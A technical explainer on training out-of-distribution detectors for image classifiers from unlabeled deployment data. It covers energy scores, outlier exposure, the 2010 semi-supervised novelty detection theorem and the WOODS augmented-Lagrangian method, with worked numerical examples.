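# Learning out-of-distribution detectors from unlabeled deployment data

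## The problem: unlabeled inputs that mix the familiar and the unknown

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that a classifier should not label. A classifier learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. One trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten labels even to a photograph of a house number. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, give unknown diseases, new astronomical phenomena and failing sensors as cases where this matters. A system that recognized such an input could hand it to a person or fall back on a more cautious policy. Many detectors learn only from the classifier's own training set, and others also use outliers that researchers picked by hand. Since 2022, a line of work on neural networks has trained detectors on the unlabeled inputs that arrive once the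 classifier is in use, which mix familiar and unknown kinds.

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the same distribution as the classifier's labeled training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs from classes that were absent from that training, and the classifier should not label them. An OOD detector accepts an input as ID or rejects it as OOD. In practice, it gives each input a score, which is higher for inputs that resemble the ID data, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold.

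### Measuring a detector

The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other, so comparing detectors requires fixing one of them. The usual metric is FPR95, the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs (lower is better). For example, if a detector scores 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, the threshold goes just below the 950th-highest ID score, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If 330 of the OOD images score above that threshold, FPR95 is 33%.

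FPR stands for "false positive rate", which confuses newcomers because most papers treat in-distribution (ID) as the positive class, so a false positive is an unknown input that the detector accepts as ID. Hendrycks and colleagues used the opposite convention in 2018. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of unknown inputs, so their figures are not directly comparable with later ones.

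FPR95 also doesn't account for how common unknown inputs are, which matters to whoever handles the rejections. If the detector above receives 10,000 inputs and a tenth are OOD, it rejects 450 familiar inputs and 670 unknown ones. About two in five rejections are then false alarms, and 330 unknown inputs still get through.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher ID score than a random OOD input, so a detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC can make a detector look better than it is, because a detector with an AUROC above 90% can still have an FPR95 of a third, as in the results that follow.

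### Scores from an ordinary classifier

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities, and the largest probability is the score. Neural networks often give very high confidence to inputs that look nothing like their training data. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset.

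Their alternative keeps what the division throws away. The energy score of an input $x$ with logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

and it is lower for familiar inputs. For the same two images the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, a gap that a threshold can use. The two scores are close relatives: the log of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so in the sum the two signals partly cancel.

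On a CIFAR-10 network, switching from confidence to energy without retraining cut average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.04% to 33.01%, with an AUROC of 91.88% for energy. But energy had a lower AUROC than confidence on texture images, 85.22% against 88.50%. Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs, and that training lowers it on in-distribution data. However, the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit. Low energy on familiar inputs is therefore a by-product of how training raises the correct logit. The loss places no constraint on inputs that never appeared in training.

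On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) reports an average FPR95 over five outlier sets of 79.94% for confidence and 72.12% for energy. Even the energy detector misses about seven in ten unknown images, which makes it a weak safeguard.

### Outlier exposure

The direct remedy is to include some unknown inputs in training. If these are labeled, a developer can add an "unknown" class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of plant-disease classifiers, does this with a sixth output. It treats the result as a rough upper bound because the method requires the unknown kinds to be identified and labeled in advance.

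Outlier exposure (OE), the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, has a weaker requirement, an auxiliary set that contains only outliers, of any kind. It trains on labeled images with the usual loss and adds a second term for each outlier $x'$. This term is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, which is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. A weight $\lambda$, 0.5 in the image experiments, balances the two. For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of images scraped from the web, and ten epochs of fine-tuning cut the 2018 version of FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the method, which Du (2025) restates in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*. First, someone must remove ID content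 from the outliers, as Hendrycks and colleagues did by removing every image in the scrape that also appears in CIFAR. Second, the outliers may not resemble the inputs the model sees in deployment.

The evidence on how much the mismatch hurts is mixed. In the 2018 experiments, a house-number classifier detected emojis better after exposure to photographs of natural scenes, so a large and varied outlier set evidently teaches a classifier something general. But a CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to CIFAR-10 images hardly improved, and adding noise to training images did not help detect new anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports gains from exposure on most benchmarks but none on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It also reports that exposure cut accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted inputs, which are known classes seen under changed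 conditions such as blur or noise. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even a carefully chosen outlier set may miss the fine distinctions that matter when the unknown classes closely resemble the known ones. Before deployment, nobody can tell which of these situations will apply.

Liu and colleagues also built an energy-based version of OE, which later papers often use as a baseline. It penalizes ID images whose energy rises above one margin and outliers whose energy falls below another. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for OE. Like OE, it needs clean outliers.

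### The mixture

A deployed classifier receives unlabeled inputs at almost no cost, and they come from the place where the detector will have to work. These are the wild data. They answer the complaint about mismatch and make the one about cleaning much worse, because most of them may be perfectly familiar. Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe them with a formula from robust statistics, the Huber contamination model:

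$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}, \qquad 0 < \pi \le 1$$

The mixture proportion π is the share of wild data that is OOD. In this mixture model, each wild input comes from the unknown distribution $P_{\text{out}}$ with probability π, and otherwise from $P_{\text{in}}$, the distribution of the training images. The learner sees the input but not which distribution it came from. Later methods, including *LoD* (2025), keep the model unchanged. It assumes that familiar inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the training data and that π and $P_{\text{out}}$ stay constant, which may not hold in a real deployment.

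At π = 1 the formula gives the clean outlier set used in OE. Running OE on a mixture as if it were clean causes problems. In the experiments of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, each training step uses 128 labeled images and 128 wild ones. At π = 0.1, about 13 of the wild images are unknown. The other 115, or nine in ten, belong to the known classes, but the outlier term wrongly pushes the network's predictions on them toward uniform too.

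Treating every unlabeled input as an outlier lowers the network's confidence on familiar inputs. For a familiar input, the labeled term of the loss pulls the prediction toward the true class with weight 1, and the outlier term pulls it toward uniform with weight λ(1 − π), which is 0.45 when λ = 0.5 and π = 0.1. With ten classes, the loss is lowest when the true class gets a probability of (1 + 0.045)/1.45, or about 0.72, compared with 1 if the outliers were clean. An unknown input still gets 0.10 for every class. The gap in highest class probability between familiar and unknown inputs therefore shrinks from 0.90 to 0.62, but a network with unlimited data and flexibility could still tell them apart.

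Real networks have neither. The loss encourages confident predictions on some familiar photographs in the training set, but on others of the same classes it also encourages uncertainty. No feature of the images separates the two groups, so a network can fit both only by memorizing individual pictures, which does not help with new ones. The only useful part of the outlier term, which encourages uncertainty on unknown images, has a weight of λπ, or 0.05.

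### The shared benchmark

Most papers on the subject measure progress on one family of experiments, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues set up to test WOODS, their method for training on the mixture under constraints. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) reused the experiments unchanged in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* to test SAL, which first filters likely outliers out of the mixture.

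The known classes are those of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training images, of which 25,000 keep their labels and 25,000 go without labels into the wild pool. The unknown part of the pool comes from one of five other collections:

- SVHN, the house numbers
- Textures, photographs of surfaces and patterns
- Places365, photographs of scenes
- LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize, two versions of another scene collection, one cropped and one shrunk to CIFAR's size

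The default π is 0.1 because most inputs in deployment are expected to be familiar. The network is a Wide ResNet-40-2, an image model with 40 layers, each twice the standard width. Training starts from an already trained classifier.

In a matched test, which the papers call "stationary", the OOD inputs come from the same source as those in the wild data. For example, the wild data contains house numbers, and the test uses other house numbers. In an unmatched, or "non-stationary", test, they come from a different source. The standard version takes the OOD inputs in the wild data from 300K Random Images, a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, and tests on the five collections above.

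Two features of the design skew some comparisons. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned their settings on a validation set that includes pure samples from the outlier source, which a deployer with only unlabeled data would not have. Du and colleagues point out that the baselines that use no wild data train on all 50,000 labeled images, while the methods that use wild data get labels for half of them.

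On this benchmark, OE degrades as the pool becomes less pure. Katz-Samuels and colleagues ran OE and its energy version on CIFAR-100 at five values of π, with 300K Random Images as the unknown part of the pool. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The matched columns are their figures for held-out images from the same source, and the unmatched columns are averages of their results on the five other collections.

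| π | OE, matched | OE, unmatched | Energy version, matched | Energy version, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| 0.5 | 53.7 | 53.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| 0.2 | 65.4 | 64.7 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| 0.1 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| 0.05 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 64.9 |

OE misses 44% of unknown images with a clean pool and 72% at the default π of 0.1. On the unmatched tests it misses 73.6%, slightly more than the 72.12% that the plain energy score misses on the same five collections without using any outliers, though the plain classifier had twice as many labels. The energy version of OE degrades less, but its miss rate still rises by about 20 points on the matched test. On CIFAR-10, OE's miss rate on the matched test starts lower but also rises, from 10.43% at π = 1 to 30.69% at π = 0.1.

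The damage depends heavily on the unknown inputs. When the pool mixes CIFAR-100 with a single narrow source, OE still works surprisingly well at 90% contamination. Its matched FPR95 at π = 0.1 is 1.57% for house numbers, 0.93% for LSUN-Resize and 3.83% for LSUN-Crop. Those images differ from CIFAR so regularly that thirteen per batch are enough. FPR95 rises to 27.89% for Textures and 60.24% for Places365, whose varied scenes look more like CIFAR photographs. Later methods set out to beat OE's average FPR95 over the five sources, 18.89%, and nearly all the room for improvement is in Textures and Places365. OE also ends with a classification accuracy of 71.65%, against 73.46% for the energy version on identical data.

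## The 2010 result that a mixture is enough to learn from

Outlier exposure degrades on a mixture because it treats each wild input as an outlier. Twelve years before WOODS, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) proved in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that a learner can instead find the best available detector from familiar inputs and a contaminated unlabeled sample, without labeled novelties and without knowing π. Scott and Blanchard (2009) had presented a first version of the theorem in *Novelty detection*.

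Blanchard and colleagues give their learner a sample of familiar inputs from $P_{\text{in}}$ and a sample of wild inputs from the Huber mixture. It looks for the detector with the lowest miss rate among those whose false alarm rate is at most a chosen α, for example 5%. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they treat novelty as the positive class, so their "false positive rate" is the false alarm rate.

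### The wild acceptance rate

Nobody can measure the miss rate directly, because nobody has labeled the unknown inputs. But anyone can count how many wild inputs a detector accepts. A wild input is familiar with probability 1 − π, and the detector then accepts it unless it raises a false alarm. With probability π the input is unknown, and the detector accepts it only by missing it. So

$$\text{wild acceptance rate} = (1-\pi)(1-\text{false alarm rate}) + \pi \times \text{miss rate}$$

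At a fixed false alarm rate, known inputs contribute a constant amount to the wild acceptance rate. If 10% of wild inputs are unknown (π = 0.1) and the false alarm rate is 5%, the wild acceptance rate is 0.855 + 0.1 × miss rate. A detector that misses 60% of unknown inputs accepts 91.5% of the wild data, and one that misses 20% accepts 87.5%. On 10,000 wild inputs, the first accepts 9,150 and the second 8,750. The difference of 400 comes entirely from unknown inputs, even though none of them are labeled.

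If π is instead 0.3, the formula becomes 0.665 + 0.3 × miss rate, and the same two detectors accept 84.5% and 72.5% of the wild data. Both figures change, but the detector with the lower miss rate still accepts less, as it would for any π above zero. A learner can therefore fix the false alarm rate using the labeled data and pick the detector that accepts the least wild data, which will also miss the fewest novelties. This works even if π cannot be estimated.

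Without the false alarm limit, the detector that accepts the least wild data is the one that rejects everything. The limit also removes the need to know π. By contrast, *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) studies a related problem in which the learner has the same two kinds of sample but tries to minimize its overall error rate. That rate weights false alarms by 1 − π and misses by π, so the best tradeoff between them depends on π.

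The impossibility proof uses an extreme case in which every input looks the same. In one world 90% of inputs are familiar, and in the other 10% are. The learner's samples look identical in both worlds, so it has to make the same choice in each. If it accepts the input, it is wrong 90% of the time in the second world, and if it rejects, it is wrong 90% of the time in the first. The best choice in either world is wrong only 10% of the time. A 5% limit on false alarms removes the difficulty, because the best detector is then the same in both worlds. It rejects a random 5% of inputs, so it catches only 5% of the unfamiliar ones, but no detector within the limit can do better.

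### The same argument as a ranking

The second derivation looks at single inputs. When the distributions have densities, dividing the mixture formula by $P_{\text{in}}$ gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The ratio on the right measures how much more typical an input is of the unknown kinds than of the familiar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in hypothesis testing, the detector with the lowest miss rate at a given false alarm rate rejects the inputs for which this ratio is highest. The learner cannot estimate this ratio because it has no clean sample from $P_{\text{out}}$, but it can estimate the ratio on the left, for example by training a classifier to tell labeled inputs from wild ones.

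The left-hand ratio rises with the right-hand one, but more slowly. At π = 0.1, the left-hand ratio is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 for an input ten times as likely under $P_{\text{out}}$ as under $P_{\text{in}}$, 1 for an input equally likely under both, and 0.9 for one that never occurs under $P_{\text{out}}$. Both ratios rank inputs in the same order, so thresholding either one at the same false alarm rate rejects the same inputs.

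### The theorem and its condition

A learner usually chooses from a restricted set of detectors, such as the networks of one architecture, and the set may not contain the ideal one. Theorem 1 covers this case if, for every limit α, some detector in the set has a false alarm rate of exactly α and the lowest miss rate of any detector in the set within the limit. Then, for any π above zero, the detectors that accept the least wild data within the limit are exactly the ones that have a false alarm rate of α and miss the fewest novelties.

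Without this condition, the learner can pick the worse of two detectors. Suppose the set holds only two, the limit on false alarms is 5% and π is 0.1. The first has a false alarm rate of 2% and misses 50% of novelties, so it accepts 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 93.2%, of the wild data. The second has a false alarm rate of 5% and misses 60%, and it accepts 91.5%. The learner would pick the second, because rejecting more familiar inputs also lowers the wild acceptance rate. Randomization fixes this. If the first detector also rejects about 3% of the inputs it would have accepted, chosen at random, its false alarm rate rises to 5%, its miss rate falls to 48.5%, and it accepts only 90.3% of the wild data. Blanchard and colleagues show that a set extended with such randomized detectors always meets the condition, up to a limiting argument.

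Suppose detector A accepts the smallest share of the wild data within the limit, but detector B, with a false alarm rate of exactly α, misses fewer novelties. The first term of the identity is as small for B as the limit allows, and the second term is smaller for B than for A. B therefore accepts less wild data than A, which contradicts the choice of A.

### The cost of rare novelties

The identity multiplies the miss rate by π before anyone can observe it, so turning an observed difference back into a miss rate means dividing by π. Errors get divided too. Theorem 1 has a second part for detectors that are only approximately the best. If a detector accepts more wild data than the optimum by an amount $\Delta$, and its false alarm rate exceeds the limit by at most ε, then

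$$\text{excess miss rate} \le \frac{\Delta + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}{\pi}$$

If two detectors both have a 5% false alarm rate but miss 60% and 50% of novelties, the first accepts on average 100 more of 10,000 wild inputs at π = 0.1, but only 10 more at π = 0.01. The number of accepted inputs also varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 29 at π = 0.1 and 23 at π = 0.01. A gap of 100 can usually be detected despite this variation, but a gap of 10 cannot. Comparing both detectors on the same inputs reduces the noise, because the inputs on which they agree cancel out, but the gap is still ten times smaller at π = 0.01. Estimating a miss rate of 50% at π = 0.01 as precisely as 10,000 wild inputs allow at π = 0.1 would take about 600,000 wild inputs.

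Labeled data also matter, because the learner uses them to estimate the false alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 25,000 held-out familiar images has a standard error of about 0.14 points. The bound multiplies the estimation error by (1 − π)/π, so an error of that size can raise the miss rate by as much as 1.2 points at π = 0.1 and 14 points at π = 0.01.

Theorem 2 applies the same reasoning to a rule that chooses, among detectors whose measured false alarm rate is within a small tolerance of the limit, the one that accepts the fewest wild examples. With high probability, its excess miss rate is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_m)/\pi$, where n and m are the sizes of the wild and labeled samples and $\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{(V\log k - \log\delta)/k}$. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of detectors is, and δ is the probability that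 the bound fails. The bound shrinks to zero as the samples grow, but slowly. For V = 10, δ = 0.05, π = 0.1 and 10,000 examples of each kind, it is 1.95 with the constant set to 1, which is uninformative because no miss rate can exceed 1. Blanchard and colleagues say that such bounds are usually too loose to use in practice. Katz-Samuels and colleagues later proved a version for a loss that can be minimized with gradient methods, and their bound also contains the factor 1/π.

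Scott and Blanchard write that the extra difficulty at small π "cannot be avoided", but it affects some measures more than others. For the share of rejections that are truly novel, the factor in Theorem 2 is one over the share of wild inputs that the best detector rejects. At π = 0.01 and a 5% limit, this factor is at most about 20, compared with 100 for the miss rate. The share of rejections that are truly novel is still low, because even a detector that missed nothing would reject about five familiar inputs for every unknown one.

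### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on the mixture model's assumption that familiar wild inputs follow the same distribution as the labeled data. Without it, the learner can no longer hold the first term of the identity constant. Suppose a fifth of the familiar wild photographs are blurred and none of the labeled ones are. A detector can then reject every blurred photograph without raising its measured false alarm rate. At π = 0.1, this cuts wild acceptance by up to 18 points, whereas catching every novelty would cut it by at most 10. The rule therefore selects a detector of blur over a detector of unknown classes, and more data would only make it do so more reliably.

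The theorem's guarantee covers only later novelties that come from the same $P_{\text{out}}$ as those in the wild sample, as they do in a matched test.

π must also be above zero. If the wild sample contains no novelties, the learner is separating two samples from the same distribution, and any difference it finds is noise. Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid for this case, which adds a small number of artificial points, spread uniformly over the input space, to the wild sample. Any real novelties outweigh the artificial points. If there are none, the detector learns to separate familiar inputs from the uniform points, and so rejects inputs where familiar data are sparse.

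### Compared with detectors that see only familiar data

The standard detectors of the time also deliberately rejected inputs where familiar data are sparse, using a threshold on the estimated density. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is the best rule only if novelties are spread evenly over the region where familiar inputs occur. Otherwise, it can fail completely.

Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, while a stuck sensor gives readings around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a 5% false alarm rate, a density detector rejects readings more than 1.96 away from zero, so it misses almost every stuck sensor, because a single reading near zero looks normal. But a wild sample with many stuck sensors has more readings near zero than normal data would. A detector that uses this excess rejects readings within 0.063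 of zero and catches 47% of the faults at the same false alarm rate.

Blanchard and colleagues claim that their detectors are "optimal (e.g., statistically consistent) regardless of the distribution on novelties". Consistency means that as both samples grow, and the set of candidate detectors grows suitably with them, the false alarm rate approaches the allowed limit and the miss rate approaches the lowest any detector could reach at that limit. They contrast this with ordinary classification, where the learner has labels from both classes and unlabeled data improve the guarantees slightly at best. Their claim concerns unlimited data, so a density detector can still do better on a small sample.

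It often did in the paper's own experiments. These used 18 standard two-class datasets with between 2 and 300 features, treating one class as familiar and mixing the other into the wild sample. Both detectors used kernel density estimates, which place a small bump on each data point and add them up. The ID-only detector thresholds the estimated density of the familiar data, and the mixture detector thresholds the ratio of the wild density to the familiar one. Three hybrids added uniform points amounting to 10%, 50% or 100% of the wild sample. The table gives each method's average rank by AUROC among the five, where 1 is best. The last column shows the best hybrid at each π.

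| π | ID only | Mixture | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.28 | 1.94 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.56 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.28 |
| 0 | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 |

Under the paper's test, a difference in ranks must reach 1.30 to be significant. The mixture detector therefore clearly beats the ID-only one at π = 0.5 and clearly loses at π = 0, while the differences at 0.1 and 0.2 could be chance. At π = 0.1, the share that later benchmarks use by default, it had the higher AUROC on only 7 of the 18 datasets. The wild samples were tiny, and in the smallest datasets they held fewer than ten novelties. The best amount of uniform data for the hybrids fell from 100% at π = 0 to 10% at π = 0.5, so a user who does not know π cannot tell which amount is best. This makes the hybrids a less safe compromise than they look.

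All seven wins at π = 0.1 came on datasets with at least 20 features. On the 60-feature splice dataset, the ID-only detector had an AUROC of 41.5%, worse than guessing, while the mixture detector reached 63.0% at π = 0.1 and 93.5% at π = 0.5. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the assumption of evenly spread novelties breaks down as the number of features grows. Photographs have thousands of features, which is encouraging for image detectors, although kernel density estimates would not work on images.

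They also chose the width of the bumps without any labeled novelties, by maximizing the AUROC between familiar and wild inputs. This works for the same reason as the theorem. A wild input that is really familiar ranks below a labeled one half the time, so the observable AUROC is (1 − π)/2 plus π times the true one. At π = 0.1, a true AUROC of 90% appears as 54%, but the same width maximizes both. Tuning this way takes more data, but it avoids the pure outlier samples that Katz-Samuels and colleagues used for validation.

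### Controlling the share of wrong rejections

When novelties are rare, most rejections can be wrong even at a fixed false alarm rate. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ranking argument but limits the false discovery rate, the average share of rejections that are familiar inputs. Its method, AdaDetect, splits the familiar sample in two and trains a classifier to separate the first part from a pool that combines the second part with the unlabeled inputs. An input's novelty score is the classifier's probability that it came from the pool.

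The familiar inputs mixed into the pool show how high a familiar input can score by chance, because the classifier treats them exactly as it treats the familiar inputs among the unlabeled ones. For each unlabeled input, AdaDetect counts how many of these reference inputs score higher. If almost none do, the input is probably novel. A standard statistical procedure then turns the counts into a list of rejections. A bad classifier makes the method miss more novelties, but the limit on wrong rejections still holds at any sample size, as long as the familiar inputs in both samples are interchangeable.

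Adding reference inputs to the unlabeled pool dilutes the novelties further. Marandon and colleagues recommend as many reference inputs as unlabeled ones, which at π = 0.1 leaves novelties as 5% of the pool. They also show that cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, leads to a score that rises with $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$ if the network is flexible enough. The hinge loss, common in older classifiers, leads only to a yes or no for each input, which is too coarse for ranking.

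## WOODS: detection as a constrained optimization problem

WOODS (short for "Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision") applies Blanchard and colleagues' rule to a neural network that must also keep sorting familiar inputs into their classes, which the original detectors did not do. Katz-Samuels and colleagues fine-tune the deployed classifier on labeled and wild data together.

### The objective

One network with weights θ does both jobs. Its classifier $f_\theta$ assigns a class, and its detector $g_\theta$ returns "in" or "out". As in the 2010 rule, training minimizes the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts, but now subject to two limits:

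$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{g_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)=\text{in}\}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{g_\theta(x_j)=\text{out}\}\le\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(x_j)\ne y_j\}\le\tau$$

Here $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_m$ are the wild inputs, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the labeled ones with classes $y_j$, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The limit α on false alarms comes from the 2010 theorem. The limit τ on classification errors is new. It is needed because the detector and the classifier share weights, so a network can get better at rejecting unknown images while becoming worse at distinguishing known classes, such as beavers and otters.

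Gradient descent cannot solve this problem directly. A tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the counts, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. WOODS therefore replaces each count with a smooth loss.

### From counts to the energy score

The classification count becomes the usual cross-entropy loss. For the detector, Katz-Samuels and colleagues use the energy score $E_\theta(x)$ with a threshold at zero, so that the detector accepts inputs with negative energy and rejects those with positive energy. They then replace the 0/1 count with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The detection part of the problem, their equation 9, becomes

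$$\min_{\theta,\,w} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{1+e^{-w E_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{\,w E_\theta(x_j)}}\le\alpha$$

where training also adjusts the slope $w$.

Equation 9 as printed matches the counting version only when the slope $w$ is negative. The detector accepts a wild input with an energy of −5, so the counting version gives it a loss of 1. For the same input, the formula above gives $1/(1+e^{5})$, or 0.007, with $w=1$ and 0.993 with $w=-1$. The labeled term should give a familiar input with an energy of −5 a loss near 0, and it does so only when $w$ is negative. The conference slides of Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the score as higher for ID samples, which is the energy with its sign reversed, and a positive slope is correct for that score.

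Equation 9 alone does not fix the sign of the slope $w$. A positive $w$ would invert the detector, so that familiar inputs have high energy. The cross-entropy loss would not prevent this, because adding a constant to every logit does not change that loss. In practice, training tends toward a negative $w$ because it starts from an ordinary classifier, which already gives familiar inputs very negative energies.

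A threshold at zero is demanding because, with ten classes, the energy is positive only if the exponentials of the ten logits sum to less than 1. If the logits are all equal, each must be below −2.30. The house number in Liu and colleagues' example had an energy of −7.11, so an ordinary classifier with this threshold would treat it as in-distribution, and training has to raise its energy by more than 7 to change that. At that energy, the sigmoid is almost flat when $w=-1$, with a gradient of about 0.0008. When $w=-0.1$, the gradient is 0.022, about 27 times larger. An adjustable slope lets training find a value at which wild inputs still produce a useful gradient.

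### What the limit on false alarms does

Like the outlier term in OE, the wild term pushes all of its inputs toward rejection, including the nine in ten that are familiar. WOODS differs from OE in how it counteracts that push.

Write $M$ for the average sigmoid loss on unknown inputs and $F$ for the average sigmoid loss on familiar ones. These are smooth versions of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. A sigmoid has the property that $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, so the cost of accepting an input and the cost of rejecting it always sum to 1. This gives the same identity as for the counts:

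$$\text{wild loss} = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi M$$

Suppose the training loss adds the false alarm loss with some weight λ. The total is then

$$\pi M + \big(\lambda-(1-\pi)\big)F + (1-\pi)$$

If λ is below 1 − π, the total falls as $F$ rises, and the detector with the lowest loss rejects everything. At π = 0.1, λ must exceed 0.9. At λ = 1, the loss counts false alarms and misses equally, because each has a net weight of 0.1. But at λ = 1.9, false alarms count ten times as much as misses, and the detector accepts nearly everything. The useful range of λ is narrow and shrinks as π does, and its location depends on π, which is unknown.

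Because WOODS constrains the false alarm loss to at most α, the developer doesn't have to guess a fixed weight for it. The algorithm raises the weight while the loss is above α and lets it fall when the loss is below.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

There are two classic ways to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The penalty method adds a multiple of the squared violation to the loss. It enforces the limit accurately only when the multiple is very large, which makes the problem numerically hard to optimize. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds the violation itself, times a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe it as specific to convex problems, in which any local minimum is also a global one. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, combines the two. For each constraint it adds a term $\psi_\beta(u,v)$, where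 $u$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit, $v$ is the current multiplier and β is the penalty weight:

$$\psi_\beta(u,v)=\begin{cases} uv+\dfrac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \beta u+v\ge 0\\[2mm] -\dfrac{v^2}{2\beta} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As an illustration, take a multiplier of 1 and a penalty weight of 2. If the false alarm loss on a batch is 0.15 and the limit is 0.05, then $u$ = 0.10. The condition holds, since 2 × 0.10 + 1 = 1.2, so

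$$\psi = 0.10\times 1 + \frac{2}{2}\times 0.10^2 = 0.11$$

The effective weight λ of the false alarm loss is the slope of ψ with respect to $u$, which is βu + v, here 1.2. At π = 0.1, this exceeds 1 − π = 0.9, so the net push on familiar inputs is toward acceptance. If the loss falls to 0.02, then $u$ = −0.03 and the effective weight drops to 0.94. Familiar inputs then have a net weight of only 0.04, compared with 0.1 for unknown ones, so the detector can reject more.

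The lower branch applies when the constrained quantity is well under its limit and the multiplier is small. With a multiplier of 0.04 and $u$ = −0.03, the sum βu + v is −0.02 and ψ is −0.0004. On this branch ψ doesn't depend on $u$, so the constraint has no effect on the gradient.

### The training loop

WOODS starts with the pre-trained network, plus a multiplier and a penalty weight for each of the two constraints ($\lambda_1$ and $\beta_1$ for false alarms, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta_2$ for classification). Each epoch, or pass through the data, runs as follows.

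1. The algorithm draws a batch of 128 labeled images and a batch of 128 wild ones.
2. It computes the batch loss, which is the average sigmoid loss on the wild images plus a ψ term for each constraint:

$$\bar\ell_{\text{wild}} + \psi_{\beta_1}\big(\bar\ell_{\text{false alarm}}-\alpha,\;\lambda_1\big) + \psi_{\beta_2}\big(\bar\ell_{\text{class}}-\tau,\;\lambda_2\big)$$

3. It takes one gradient step on the network's weights to reduce this loss, then returns to step 1 until the epoch ends. The multipliers and penalty weights stay fixed throughout the epoch.
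4. At the end of the epoch it updates each multiplier by adding a step size $\mu_2$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to that multiplier. On the upper branch of ψ this derivative is simply $u$. With a step size of 1 and a violation of 0.10, a multiplier of 1 becomes 1.10.
5. It measures the false alarm loss on the whole labeled set. If this exceeds α by more than a tolerance, the algorithm multiplies $\beta_1$ by a factor γ greater than 1. It does the same for the classification loss, τ and $\beta_2$.
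6. The next epoch starts from the current weights.

Step 4 of the published listing takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights θ. This must be a mistake, because the general description a few lines earlier takes it with respect to λ, and only that gradient has the right number of entries.

In the experiments, α is 0.05, the tolerance is 0.05, and τ is twice the loss of the pre-trained network. The researchers tried 1.1 and 1.5 for γ and 0.1, 1 and 2 for the multiplier's step size. Ten epochs in a row with a violated constraint multiply the penalty weight by 58 when γ = 1.5, but by only 2.6 when γ = 1.1. Training lasts 100 epochs in the matched tests.

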